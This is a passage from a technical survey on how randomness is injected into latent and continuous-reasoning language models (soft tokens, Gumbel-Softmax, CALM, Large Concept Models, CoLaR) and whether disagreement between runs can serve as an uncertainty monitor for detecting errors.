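Replacing a sampled token with a soft token is exact if the model's output for a mixture of tokens is the same mixture of its outputs for each token. Doing this at every step would combine all the chains into a single pass, and sampling only at the answer stage would then be enough.

Suppose the model answers 12 with probability 0.9 after "add" and 0.1 after "multiply". The correct total probability of 12 is $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.58$, and if there is only one other answer, the entropy is 0.68 nats. But if the model treats the mixture as though it had read "add", it answers 12 with probability 0.9 and the entropy is 0.33 nats, so about half of the uncertainty is lost before the answer stage.

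### The top token dominates

Pretrained models seem to behave in this second way, according to *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2025). They ran soft thinking with QwQ-32B on competition mathematics problems and collected nearly a million reasoning steps. At each step they compared the model's next prediction after the soft token with its predictions after the most probable token alone and after the runner-up alone. The Jensen–Shannon divergence from the top token's prediction was concentrated around zero, while the divergence from the runner-up's was often close to its maximum.

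Some of this is unavoidable, because when the top token has 99% of the probability, the soft token is practically that token's embedding. In a more telling experiment, Wu and colleagues used steps where the two leading tokens led to clearly different continuations, and set the tokens' weights by hand to 0.6 and 0.4. They followed the computation with the logit lens, which applies the output matrix to intermediate layers to see which words score highest there. Both continuations gained strength in the first two or three layers. After that, the overlap with the top token's continuation rose to 100%, while the other continuation faded despite its token's 40% weight.

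Over a whole chain, this makes soft thinking resemble greedy decoding. Its sequence of top tokens was much closer to the greedy text chain than sampled text was, although the two diverged as the reasoning went on. This is a problem for a monitor, because the answer distribution then reflects roughly one path.

Wu and colleagues attribute the dominance to both the transformer architecture and next-token training. Training seems to matter more, given the results in *Continuous Chain of Thought Enables Parallel Exploration and Reasoning*, where Gozeten, Ildiz and colleagues (2026) trained very small transformers from scratch to predict mixtures of all the states reachable at each step. One task was to choose plus or minus signs for a list of numbers so that the total is as small as possible without being negative. Models trained on mixtures solved 98.9% of these puzzles, compared with 84.9%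 for models trained on one path at a time. So a transformer can use several paths in one vector, but ordinary pretraining doesn't teach it to.

### Dirichlet and Gumbel-Softmax sampling

To get different runs, Wu and colleagues replace the weights $p_i$ with random weights $y_i$. They require the new weights to form a valid probability distribution, reflect the original prediction without bias, and stay soft instead of collapsing onto one token. *LEPO* (2026), which trains latent reasoners by reinforcement learning, adopts nearly the same three conditions.

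One option is to draw the weights from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of numbers that sum to 1:

$$(y_1, \dots, y_n) \sim \text{Dirichlet}(\gamma p_1, \dots, \gamma p_n).$$

A large $\gamma$ keeps the draws close to the original probabilities, and a small one pushes nearly all the weight onto a single token. The other option, Gumbel-Softmax, adds Gumbel noise $\epsilon_i$ to each log-probability and applies a softmax where ordinary sampling would take the largest total:

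$$y_i = \frac{\exp\left((\log p_i + \epsilon_i)/\tau_g\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left((\log p_j + \epsilon_j)/\tau_g\right)}.$$

In the earlier example of token sampling, three tokens had totals of 2.37, 3.25 and −0.19, and the middle one was selected. With $\tau_g = 0.5$, Gumbel-Softmax turns the same totals into weights of about 0.146, 0.853 and 0.001. With $\tau_g = 0.1$, the middle token's weight rises to 0.9999.

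The two methods are unbiased in different senses. For a step with two candidates of probability 0.7 and 0.3, Dirichlet weights average exactly those values, but with $\gamma = 4$ the less likely token has the larger weight in only about 18% of draws. Gumbel-Softmax at $\tau_g = 0.5$ gives the likelier token an average weight of about 0.67 instead of 0.7, but the less likely token has the larger weight in exactly 30% of draws. The 30% follows from the Gumbel-max identity and holds for every $\tau_g$, because dividing all the totals by $\tau_g$ leaves their order unchanged.

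If pretrained models mostly follow the leading token, how often each token leads matters more than its average weight. In that case, the model would follow each branch about as often with Gumbel-Softmax as with ordinary sampling, while Dirichlet draws at this setting would make it follow the likelier branch more often.

Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to whether softness can be adjusted without losing randomness. They measured softness by the entropy of the weights and randomness by the divergence from the original probabilities. Changing $\tau_g$ adjusted the softness while the randomness stayed high, whereas changing $\gamma$ always raised one and lowered the other. Their measure of randomness doesn't show whether the draws stray from the original distribution in the right proportions.

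They tested all the variants on eight benchmarks of mathematics, science questions and programming, with $\gamma = 4$ and $\tau_g = 0.5$ because those values performed well. The averages below come from the eight individual scores, since three of the printed averages do not match them:

| Model (32 billion parameters) | Greedy text | Sampled text | Soft, no noise | Soft, Dirichlet | Soft, Gumbel |
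|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 71.6% | 78.5% | 71.5% | 78.4% | 79.6% |
| QwQ | 82.6% | 82.4% | 80.1% | 81.4% | 83.6% |
| Skywork-OR1 | 76.8% | 83.0% | 79.2% | 83.1% | 84.6% |

Without noise, soft thinking was less accurate than sampled text on all three models, although Zhang and colleagues had reported gains of up to 2.5 points on a different set of benchmarks. With Gumbel noise, soft thinking was 1.1 to 1.6 points more accurate than sampled text. That advantage may depend on model size, because Zheng and colleagues found the same method slightly worse than sampled text on three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

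### Gaussian noise and averages of sampled tokens

Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths*, add noise to the finished soft token instead of its weights:

$$\tilde s = s + \sigma\,\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

They set $\sigma$ to 0.33 times the root-mean-square norm of the token embeddings. The noise gave reinforcement learning the varied attempts it needs. Models trained with it matched models trained on ordinary text in single-run accuracy and had higher pass@32 on average. But they did best when they reasoned in ordinary tokens at inference, so noise that helps in training isn't necessarily a good way to sample afterwards. Training also tolerated noise up to about three times stronger, so the results don't identify a best scale.

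Gaussian noise has the same strength whether the model gives its next token a probability of 0.999 or 0.5. Zheng and colleagues also object that one cannot trace a change in the vector back to particular token probabilities, because a vocabulary has many more tokens than an embedding has dimensions, which makes the embeddings linearly dependent. The noisy vector may not correspond to any mixture of tokens.

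A third approach, from Gozeten and colleagues, is to draw $K$ tokens from the model's distribution and average their embeddings:

$$z = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{r=1}^{K} e_{i_r}.$$

With $K = 1$ this is ordinary token sampling, and as $K$ grows it approaches the deterministic soft token. The average is an unbiased estimate of the soft token for every $K$. Gozeten and colleagues assume that the model's output for a mixture of tokens is the same mixture of its outputs for the individual tokens, and that its output depends only on the latest token. Under these assumptions, they prove that the expected answer distribution is the same for every $K$ and that estimating it to a given accuracy takes $1/K$ as many runs as ordinary sampling.

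The way the model decodes its answer then matters for a monitor. Suppose "add" has probability 0.7 and always leads to 12, while "multiply" has probability 0.3 and always leads to 15. If the assumption holds and the software samples the final answer, 30% of runs give 15 for any $K$. If the software decodes the answer greedily, 15 appears only when "multiply" makes up the majority of the $K$ draws. With $K = 9$, that happens in about 10% of runs, and the answer entropy falls from 0.61 to 0.32 nats, even though the model's probabilities are the same. A pretrained model that follows the dominant token would behave much like the greedy case, so a larger $K$ would produce less disagreement between runs.

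*Learning to Reason with Mixture of Tokens* (2025) draws tokens without replacement and then mixes them. *Text Generation Beyond Discrete Token Sampling* (2025) is closest to ordinary sampling, because it draws one token in the usual way. It then blends that token's embedding with those of the other tokens in the distribution, giving the sampled token more weight when the model is confident.

### What the vocabulary distribution adds

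Noise drawn from the vocabulary distribution adapts to the model's confidence at each step. If one token has a probability of 0.999, another token gets the largest weight in the Gumbel-Softmax mixture about once in a thousand draws. If two tokens each have a probability of 0.5, each gets the largest weight about half the time. Pretraining also fitted these probabilities to text at temperature 1. Disagreement between Gumbel runs is therefore more likely to reflect the model's uncertainty than disagreement under isotropic noise, which has the same strength in every direction.

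The claim weakens when the sampler departs from those probabilities. Wu and colleagues ran their models at a temperature of 0.6, which turns a 70/30 split into roughly 80/20 before the Gumbel noise is added. They also kept only the 30 most probable tokens and cut the distribution off at 95% of the total probability. Text samplers often do the same, so soft tokens are at no disadvantage, but neither method can produce the rare alternatives that these cutoffs remove.

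Choosing $\tau_g$ is a problem that text sampling doesn't have. *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (2025) explains, in the context of simulations, that Gumbel-Softmax becomes exact categorical sampling as $\tau_g$ approaches zero, while a high $\tau_g$ mutes the noise. At very high values, all candidates receive nearly equal weights, so the runs become alike again. Pretraining provides no natural value of $\tau_g$ other than zero, where the method is ordinary text generation. Any other value feeds the model mixtures that were absent from pretraining, so it computes the next step's probabilities from an unfamiliar input.

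Some models replace the vocabulary distribution altogether. *A Model with No Head and Many Thoughts* (Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues, 2026) swaps the output matrix for a smaller one during reasoning. The smaller matrix has 12,288 or 24,576 directions, which start out as common tokens before reinforcement learning changes them. Gumbel noise still produces varied runs, but it now acts on a distribution over these learned directions, which was never fitted to text data. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this method had a higher average pass@32 than SofT-GRPO, the method of Zheng and colleagues (86.2% compared with 85.2%), but lower single-run accuracy (57.3% compared with 61.4%).

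### Reading words where none belong

A vocabulary distribution means even less at a position where the model was never trained to predict words. Kshirsagar (2026) faced this problem in *The Weight of Silence* with a 14-billion-parameter model that picks chess moves after four Coconut-style thoughts. To make the thoughts random, Kshirsagar applied the output matrix at each thought position, divided the logits by a temperature, added Gumbel noise, and fed back the embedding of the highest-scoring token. Because the temperature is applied before the noise, it is the ordinary sampling temperature, not $\tau_g$.

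At temperature 1, the thoughts hardly varied, because the top token was selected almost every time. At temperature 8, the output was incoherent. Kshirsagar settled on a temperature of 4 and allowed only the 20 most probable tokens at each position.

A rough calculation shows how both failures can occur in the same model. Suppose the top token leads each of about 150,000 others by 20 logits. At temperature 1, the others have a combined probability of about 0.03%. At temperature 8, the lead shrinks to 2.5 logits and the top token's probability falls to about 0.008%, so nearly every draw comes from the tail. At temperature 4, with sampling limited to 20 candidates, the top token has a probability of about 89%.

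The lack of variation at temperature 1 can't reflect justified confidence, because this model's moves were legal only 48% of the time. A monitor that relied on agreement between its thoughts would have passed many illegal moves. Zou and colleagues found much flatter readings in Coconut. The loss doesn't constrain whether readings are peaked or flat, so either shape is weak evidence about what the model knows.

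Switching to sampled thoughts lowered the share of legal moves to 44%. Reinforcement learning raised it to 50%, compared with 61% after the same amount of training with deterministic thoughts. Causal experiments on this model suggest that the content of its thoughts has little effect on its moves anyway.

### Training with the noise

SofT-GRPO trains a model to reason with Gumbel noise. A soft token, like a continuous thought, lacks the explicit probability that reinforcement learning needs. Zheng and colleagues get round this by assigning the probability to the noise. They record each noisy total $g_i = \log p_i + \epsilon_i$ while the model reasons. After scoring the answers, they hold the recorded totals fixed and compute their log-density under the updated probabilities:

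$$\log p(g) = \sum_i \left[-(g_i - \log p_i) - e^{-(g_i - \log p_i)}\right].$$

Raising this value for successful runs increases the probabilities of the tokens that ranked highest in those runs. Unlike in ordinary GRPO, the update can change the probabilities of several tokens at each step.

Zheng and colleagues used a sampling temperature of 1, the five most probable tokens and $\tau_g = 0.1$. With $\tau_g$ this low, the tokens are barely soft, and even when two are equally likely, one of them gets more than 99% of the weight in about 77% of draws. Training collapsed when they raised $\tau_g$ to 0.25 or removed the 95% cutoff. They attribute the collapse to inputs outside the region covered by pretraining. Compared with reinforcement learning on text, SofT-GRPO raised single-run accuracy by only 0.13 points on average and pass@32 by 2.19. When they trained with Gaussian noise on the probabilities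 instead, the smallest model's average accuracy fell from 56.3% to 53.8%.

Gumbel noise is now trained-in noise, in the sense used earlier. That doesn't bring the probabilities closer to the frequencies in the data, because reinforcement learning rewards correct answers instead of a match with those frequencies. If "add" leads to the right answer 60% of the time and "multiply" 40%, always choosing "add" earns the highest expected reward. Gozeten and colleagues saw probabilities concentrate in a similar way when they trained a small text model with averaged tokens. The average entropy at the first reasoning step fell from 0.32 to 0.03 with $K = 1$, and from 0.45 to 0.12 with $K = 6$. The loss of variety is not uniform, however, since entropy rose at one later step in a slightly larger model.

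*DLaR* adjusts the randomness during training. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *DLaR*, argue that uncertain steps need more exploration than confident ones, and they set $\tau_g$ separately at each step:

$$\tau_g = \tau_{\text{base}}\,(1 + 0.5\,u), \qquad u = 0.7\,(1-c) + 0.3\,\frac{h}{\ln |V|}.$$

Here $c$ is the probability of the top token, $h$ is the entropy of the distribution, and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. The base value falls from 0.35 to 0.02 during training, so the soft tokens are almost ordinary sampled tokens by the end.

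The adjustment for uncertainty is tiny. In the paper's Llama-3.2-1B model, the top token's probability stayed above 0.97 throughout the latent steps, and at that level the formula raises $\tau_g$ by less than 2%. A higher $\tau_g$ also doesn't make a different token more likely to get the largest weight, since it only blends the candidates more evenly. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, removing the adjustment lowered average accuracy from 46.8% to 42.2%. That seems like a large drop for such a small change, but 3.75 of the 4.6 points come from six problems on a 40-problem benchmark.

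### Voting, entropy and errors

None of these studies appears to have tested whether disagreement between soft-token runs predicts errors. They mostly report accuracy and pass@N.

The closest evidence comes from the majority votes that Zheng and colleagues report. After SofT-GRPO training, voting over 32 runs raised their 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 61.4% to 75.5%. Without the training, voting raised accuracy from 56.3% to 73.0% for Gumbel soft thinking and from 58.1% to 75.4% for ordinary text sampling. Voting over Coconut's dropout runs gained only about one point, but the models are too different for a clean comparison, since Zheng and colleagues' model reasons for thousands of steps and Coconut for six. Still, the large gains mean that wrong answers varied enough for correct ones to win many votes, about as they do in text sampling.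 A consistency monitor depends on the same variation.

Entropy within a single run is less promising. Zhang and colleagues treat low entropy as a sign of confidence, and their Cold Stop rule ends the reasoning once entropy has stayed low for several steps. But Luo and colleagues sampled eight runs per GSM8K question from a model trained with *DLaR* and found that the correct runs had higher entropy than the incorrect ones, especially in the middle of the reasoning. A monitor that treated high entropy at those steps as doubt would tend to flag the correct runs. The pattern may come from *DLaR*'s training, which encourages exploration. It also concerns the word probabilities inside each run, so final answers could still disagree more across runs on the questions the model gets wrong.

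## Generators trained to turn random seeds into text

Soft-token methods draw their randomness from a distribution over the vocabulary. Embedding-space generators predict vectors that stand for whole phrases or sentences, which are too numerous to list in a vocabulary. Some of these generators instead take a *seed* of random numbers as an extra input and are trained to turn different seeds into different text.

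If the training objective makes each output appear about as often as it does in the data, the seed has a natural scale, just as token sampling has a natural temperature of 1.

### From four tokens to one vector

In *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) introduce CALM, which generates text in chunks of $K$ tokens, usually four. They first train an *autoencoder*, a pair of small networks in which the encoder compresses a chunk into one vector and the decoder turns the vector back into tokens.

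A vector with ten components was enough to recover more than 99.9% of the tokens, but a small error in the vector could make it decode to unrelated words. Shao and colleagues therefore had the encoder output a Gaussian distribution instead of a single point. They also randomly removed 15% of the input tokens and 15% of the vector's components during training. The final version has 128 components and still recovers over 99.9% of tokens when noise with a standard deviation of about 0.3 is added to the vector. A consistency monitor needs this robustness because two nearly identical vectors should decode to the same words. If two runs disagree, the generator probably produced vectors that differed by more than a small error.

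To generate a chunk, a transformer processes the text so far and computes a hidden state $h$. A network called the *generative head*, with about a tenth of the model's parameters, receives $h$ and a noise vector $\varepsilon$ whose components are drawn uniformly between −0.5 and 0.5. It refines the noise through a stack of layers, using $h$ in each one, and outputs the chunk's vector. The decoder turns this vector into text by taking the most probable token at each position, and those tokens become part of the next input.

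All the randomness comes from $\varepsilon$. The model draws a new $\varepsilon$ for each chunk, so early draws affect later chunks, as in token sampling. CALM isn't a latent reasoner like Coconut, since any reasoning it does between chunks appears as words.

### Training and evaluation without likelihoods

The generative head produces samples, but no practical formula gives the probability of a particular vector. That rules out cross-entropy, so Shao and colleagues train with an *energy loss* that needs only samples. If $x$, $x'$ and $x''$ are independent draws from the model and $y$ is the vector of the real text, the loss is

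$$2\,\mathbb{E}\|x-y\| - \mathbb{E}\|x'-x''\|.$$

The first term pulls the draws towards the real text, and the second rewards draws that differ from each other.

Suppose a passage has two possible continuations, represented by vectors at 1 and −1 on a line, and 70% of the training examples use the first. If the model draws the first with probability $q$ and otherwise draws the second, the average loss is $4q^2 - 5.6q + 2.8$. This is 1.2 if the model always picks the more common continuation and 1.0 if it splits its draws evenly. The minimum, 0.84, is at $q = 0.7$. This loss is a *strictly proper* scoring rule, meaning that only the true distribution optimises it, and so is cross-entropy. Sampling with the seed at its trained scale therefore has much the same justification as sampling at temperature 1.

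If the distances in the formula are squared, the loss depends only on the mean of the draws. A model that always output 0.4, the average of the two continuations, would then have the same loss as one that drew both in the right proportions. When Shao and colleagues tried squared distances, the model's score on their main metric fell to zero.

That metric, BrierLM, also uses only samples. It is based on the Brier score, which for a predicted distribution $P$ and a real outcome $y$ is

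$$2P(y) - \sum_x P(x)^2.$$

The sum is the probability that two independent draws match. Two draws therefore give an unbiased estimate of the score, calculated by adding one point for each draw that equals $y$ and subtracting one if the draws equal each other. The subtraction penalises a model whose draws match each other more often than its accuracy justifies. In the 70/30 example, a model with the right proportions averages 0.58, while one that always gives the more common continuation averages 0.40.

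BrierLM combines these scores for sequences of one to four tokens. On ordinary transformers, where both can be computed, its correlation with cross-entropy was −0.966. A CALM model with 371 million parameters scored 5.72, compared with 6.05 for a transformer with 281 million, and used 44% less computation in training. The test used Wikipedia text, so it didn't measure how well the samples would distinguish questions CALM can answer from those it can't.

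### Temperature from samples alone

Lowering the temperature normally means rescaling logits, which CALM doesn't have for whole chunks. Shao and colleagues found a way to lower it by comparing samples instead. At temperature $T$, an output with original probability $P(x)$ should appear with probability proportional to $P(x)^{1/T}$. For $T = 1/2$ that is $P(x)^2$, which is also the probability of drawing $x$ twice in a row. So the software draws two outputs, keeps the output if they match, and otherwise starts again.

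With three possible outputs of probability 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, matching pairs occur with probability 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. The software keeps 46% of pairs, and the kept outputs have probabilities of about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Each result takes 4.3 draws on average. For $T = 1/3$, three draws have to match, and so on.

Other temperatures need a second stage. Write $1/T = n + \alpha$, where $n$ is a whole number and $\alpha$ is a fraction. After $n$ matching draws have produced a candidate, the software keeps drawing. If the next draw matches the candidate, it accepts the candidate. If the $i$-th draw of this stage doesn't match, it starts the whole procedure again with probability $\alpha/i$ and otherwise draws once more. For a candidate with probability $p$, the chance of acceptance is

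$$p\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}(1-p)^k\prod_{i=1}^{k}\left(1-\frac{\alpha}{i}\right) = p^{\alpha}.$$

At $T = 2/3$, for example, $n = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$. The three outputs pass the second stage 77%, 55% and 32% of the time, which gives final probabilities of about 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05.

The method is exact, but it can require many draws. At $T = 0.1$, ten draws in a row have to match, which takes about 1,650 draws per result even in this small example. Temperatures just below 1 can also require many draws, because a rare candidate may take a very long time to appear again. In the worst case, the expected number of draws approaches the number of possible chunks. Temperature 1 needs only one draw, so a monitor that samples there, as Farquhar and colleagues did, can skip the procedure.

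For low temperatures, Shao and colleagues also propose an approximation that reuses draws. It takes a batch of $N$ outputs, counts how many matching groups of $n$ each distinct output could form, and picks an output with probability proportional to its count. At $T = 1/2$, the groups are pairs. If ten draws contain three outputs six, three and one times, those outputs form 15, 3 and 0 pairs. The method therefore picks the first output with probability $15/18 \approx 0.83$, the second with probability 0.17, and never picks the third. If the true probabilities of the outputs are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the exact values are 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. This bias vanishes as the batch grows. If no output appears $n$ times, the method uses smaller matching groups or, if necessary, a single draw.

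Batch size then matters more than the temperature setting. With $T$ fixed at 1/3, a batch of about 100 gave roughly the accuracy and diversity of an ordinary transformer at temperature 0.6, and a batch of 200 matched temperature 0.5. A researcher comparing CALM's answer entropy with a text model's would have to match the two models on measured accuracy and diversity, because the same temperature setting can produce different amounts of randomness.

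Shao and colleagues suggest rescaling the input noise as a future alternative that would need less computation. That would bring back the problem of added noise, because the energy loss trains the generator only for noise at the scale used in training.

### Averages and seeds in Large Concept Models

*Large Concept Models* (Barrault, Duquenne and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier generator from Meta that has no seed. The model represents each sentence by one vector from SONAR, an existing encoder and decoder that supports 200 languages. It reads the vectors of the preceding sentences and predicts the next one, which SONAR decodes into words.

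The simplest version, Base-LCM, minimises the squared distance between its prediction and the real next vector. If a story could continue equally well with a sentence at vector $a$ or one at vector $b$, the best prediction under this loss is $(a+b)/2$. Base-LCM takes no random input, so it gives the same vector each time, and that vector may not correspond to any sensible sentence.

The results fit this explanation. On web text, Base-LCM's predicted vectors were closer to the real ones than those of the two diffusion versions (a distance of 0.204, against 0.265 and 0.279). But after the vectors were decoded into words and encoded again, Base-LCM and the better diffusion version tied at 0.261. Base-LCM's stories scored 0.48 for coherence, compared with 0.94 and 0.97 for the diffusion versions. A monitor that ran Base-LCM repeatedly would get the same sentence every time, even though that sentence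 might be a blend of several incompatible ones.

The diffusion versions start from Gaussian noise and remove it over 40 steps. Training adds noise to real sentence vectors and teaches the network to recover the originals, again with squared error. This loss still favours averages, but now over the sentences that could have produced a given noisy vector.

Suppose two equally likely sentences sit at 1 and −1, and a noisy value is 0.8 times the original plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.6. The best guess of the original is 0.71 for a noisy value of 0.4, because the sentence at 1 is much more likely to have produced it, and −0.71 for a noisy value of −0.4. At the start there is only noise, so the best guess is 0, midway between the sentences. As the noise falls, the current vector becomes increasingly likely to have come from one of them, and the process ends at that sentence.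 Different starting noise, and fresh noise added at later steps, can therefore lead to different sentences.

At its natural settings, this noise is trained in. Barrault and colleagues changed two of those settings when generating text. They reduced the standard deviation of the starting noise to 0.6, although training had used 1, because the text was most relevant to its context at scales between 0.5 and 0.7. They also used *classifier-free guidance*, which exaggerates the difference between predictions made with and without the context. At their guidance scale of 3, the target distribution is proportional to

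$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{context})^3}{p(x)^2}.$$

If two sentences are equally common in general but have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 in this context, guidance changes the split to about 0.77 and 0.23. The entropy falls from 0.67 to 0.54 nats even though the model has no new information about which sentence is right. Someone using the seeds to measure uncertainty would want to turn guidance off or at least keep it fixed.

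SONAR can also cause disagreement itself. Barrault and colleagues call some of its vectors "fragile" because a small perturbation can drastically change the meaning of the decoded sentence. Two seeds might then yield nearly the same vector but different words. Training the decoder on noisy vectors made it more accurate, which should reduce this problem.

Qiu et al. extend the approach to images and video in *Unified Vision–Language Modeling via Concept Space Alignment*, where they train a successor, V-LCM, with the same diffusion objective.

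### CoLaR's probabilistic latent head

*Think Silently, Think Fast* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces CoLaR, which samples its latent reasoning steps from a learned distribution. CoLaR compresses the embeddings of several reasoning tokens into one by adding them and dividing by the square root of their number. A *latent head* predicts the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of a Gaussian for each component of the next compressed embedding. The model samples from these Gaussians and uses the result as its next input.

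Tan and colleagues tried two losses for the head, and they give the noise different meanings. The first is the negative log-likelihood of the real next embedding $e$. For a Gaussian, leaving out a constant, it is

$$\frac{(e-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \ln\sigma.$$

For a given $\mu$, this is lowest when $\sigma^2$ equals the average squared error of the prediction. The head therefore learns to use more noise at steps that are harder to predict, including steps that are harder to predict because they can be worded in different ways.

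This version fitted simple arithmetic poorly, so Tan and colleagues introduced a second loss, which they call soft-MSE. It adds the squared error of the noisy prediction to a reward for entropy with weight $\alpha$. Averaging over the noise and dropping constants leaves

$$(\mu-e)^2 + \sigma^2 - \alpha\ln\sigma.$$

The terms containing $\sigma$ do not contain $e$, so setting their derivative to zero gives $\sigma = \sqrt{\alpha/2}$ for every question and every step, however predictable the next embedding is. The experimenter therefore sets the noise scale by choosing $\alpha$, much as they would choose the scale of Gaussian noise added to a Coconut trajectory. A trained network may not reach this optimum exactly, but the loss does not reward it for using more noise on uncertain steps.

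| CoLaR latent head | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| Deterministic | 39.7% |
| Gaussian, soft-MSE loss | 40.1% |
| Gaussian, likelihood loss | 32.3% |

These results are for embeddings that each cover two tokens. The head whose noise scale depends on the data was about eight points less accurate than the one whose scale doesn't.

Even with the likelihood loss, a single Gaussian cannot represent two separate alternatives, which is a milder form of Base-LCM's averaging problem. If the next embedding is equally likely to be 1 or −1, the best fit has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and 38% of draws land within half a unit of 0, where there is no real continuation.

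On MATH, a harder benchmark, Tan and colleagues trained with the likelihood loss and then with reinforcement learning. The accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from 8.9% to 14.3%, and the average number of latent steps fell from 57 to 10. Reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers, so after this stage $\sigma$ no longer has to match the prediction error.

### Random starts that converge

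A random input doesn't always produce varied outputs. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a 3.5-billion-parameter model that passes its hidden state through the same block of layers many times before it predicts a token. The state starts as Gaussian noise $s_0$, and each pass computes

$$s_i = R(e, s_{i-1}),$$

where $e$ is a representation of the text so far and $R$ is the repeated block. After the last pass, further layers turn the state into ordinary token probabilities.

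Geiping and colleagues use random starts to stabilise the loop and encourage it to reach the same final state from any starting point, a property called *path independence*. Restarting the model from several random states produced similar trajectories, including the same fixed points and orbits. The design therefore discourages the variation between runs that a sampler is meant to produce. If the operator varied only $s_0$ and decoded greedily, the runs would mostly agree, whether the answer was right or wrong.

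However, if each pass shrinks the difference between two starts by 20%, 41% of the difference remains after four passes, but less than 0.1% remains after 32. In that case, disagreement between starts would mainly mean that the computation had stopped too early.

The model converges at different speeds on different tokens. When Geiping and colleagues stopped the loop as soon as successive predictions were nearly the same, questions about moral scenarios needed about 3.5 more passes on average than questions about high-school mathematics. Slow convergence might be a useful warning sign, but a single run is enough to measure it. To get several answers to the same question, an operator can sample the output tokens as usual.

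### Monitors that still work

Count-only semantic entropy needs only the finished text, so it works with any of these models whose outputs vary, but the likelihood-weighted version is harder to apply.

| Model | What varies between runs | Count-only entropy | Likelihood-weighted entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CALM | Noise for each chunk | Available | Unavailable |
| Base-LCM | Nothing | Always zero | Unavailable |
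| Diffusion LCM | Starting noise and noise added later | Available | Unavailable |
| CoLaR | Latent draws and answer tokens | Available | Answer tokens only |
| Recurrent-depth model | Sampled tokens | Available | Available |

CoLaR's probability density for each latent draw would work badly as a weight. With 2,048 independent components, the log-density of a Gaussian draw varies by about 32 nats between draws, purely by chance. That is a factor of about $10^{14}$ in density, so one of the ten runs would usually receive nearly all the weight.

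CALM can estimate how often each answer occurs with less computation. If an answer fits into one chunk, the transformer needs to run only once, and the head can then draw a thousand answers from the same hidden state. If the most common answer has a probability of 0.7, a thousand draws estimate that probability with a standard error of about 0.014, compared with about 0.14 for ten draws. For longer answers, each sample needs its own complete run because each chunk affects the next.

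Counting the sampled answers in each group becomes less useful as answers get longer. *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (2025) points out that when almost every answer forms its own group, entropy based only on those counts is close to its maximum, however similar the groups are.

Two alternatives avoid this without using likelihoods. Kernel language entropy, as *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes it, replaces the groups with a graph of which answers entail which, so partial agreement also counts. *Directional Concentration Uncertainty* (2026) converts the answers into embeddings and measures how widely their directions spread. The second method could be convenient for a Large Concept Model, which already represents its sentences as embeddings, but fragile vectors might distort the result.

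### Uncertainty tests on diffusion language models

No published uncertainty test seems to cover CALM, Large Concept Models, CoLaR's latent draws or the recurrent-depth model's random starts. The closest large study is of *masked diffusion* models, which start with a row of blank tokens and fill them in over several steps. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Diffusion Models* (Vazhentsev, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026) tested four such models on eight datasets.

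These models also lack an exact likelihood for a finished answer. One substitute is to hide random subsets of the answer's tokens and measure how well the model predicts them, which estimates a bound on the likelihood. Vazhentsev and colleagues also score an answer by the fraction of steps at which the model's intermediate guess differs from it in meaning, so a difference at 10 of 40 steps gives 0.25. They prove that, for a perfectly calibrated model and an ideal measure of meaning, the average score cannot exceed the model's training loss, so it can serve as a rough measure of difficulty.

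Combining these signals came close to the best methods based on repeated sampling, with up to 100 times less extra computation. More relevant to a consistency monitor, repeated sampling still performed best, even though these models don't write from left to right. But masked diffusion starts from the same fully masked sequence every time and gets its variety from choosing tokens, so the result is only indirect evidence about models that start from continuous noise.

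Other methods estimate uncertainty from the denoising steps. *Optimizing Decoding Paths in Masked Diffusion Models by Quantifying Uncertainty* (2025) measures uncertainty along the whole path and steers generation towards paths with less. Weng, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *TRE*, detect hallucinations from the entropy in one run and give later steps more weight because they found them more informative. One of Vazhentsev and colleagues' proposed scores gives earlier steps more weight. The two weightings don't necessarily conflict, since TRE measures uncertainty about individual tokens and the Vazhentsev score measures changes in the meaning of the whole answer.

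Continuous diffusion language models are closer to the Large Concept Model because they turn random noise into token embeddings. *ELF* (2026) stays in embedding space until the last step, when it converts the vectors into tokens. *ConvergeFlow* (2026) describes several recent models of this kind as competitive with discrete diffusion models.

One of them, *LangFlow* (2026), can compute a bound on the likelihood of a text. Likelihood-weighted semantic entropy could use that bound in place of the exact value, but the gap between the two may differ from answer to answer. If the gap is one nat larger for one answer than for another, their relative weights are wrong by a factor of 2.7. *LangFlow* also reports lower entropy in its generated text than some discrete models. If repeated answers to the same question also had lower entropy, a threshold set on a discrete model would flag too few errors.

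The most relevant result on trained-in noise comes from FLaRe. When a decoder wrote out its reasoning, FLaRe repeated far fewer of its errors across runs than the models with added noise did. FLaRe also differed from those models in training and accuracy, so the seed may not account for the whole gap.

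## Error-detection experiments with noise in ordinary language models

Ordinary language models allow a more direct test of added noise, because they already have a token sampler to compare it with. Several studies have checked whether answers that change under noise are more often wrong.

### Noise as the only source of variation

Liu and colleagues came closest to testing a consistency monitor. They add noise to the outputs of a transformer's MLP blocks, the feed-forward layers that alternate with attention. In Llama-2-7B-chat, they perturb the top layers, 20 to 32. For each answer, they use one noise vector across all of those layers and all tokens, so each answer comes from a slightly altered version of the model.

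The experiments reuse one noise vector across layers because transformers add each layer's output to a running total, where independent draws would partly cancel. On GSM8K with Llama-3.2-3B, the AUROC was 76.53% without noise, 80.20% with a separate draw for each layer and 82.70% with a shared draw (chance is 50%). However, both versions used the same noise scale. Over eight or nine layers, a shared draw makes the total noise vary about three times as much as separate draws do, so some of its advantage may come from stronger noise.

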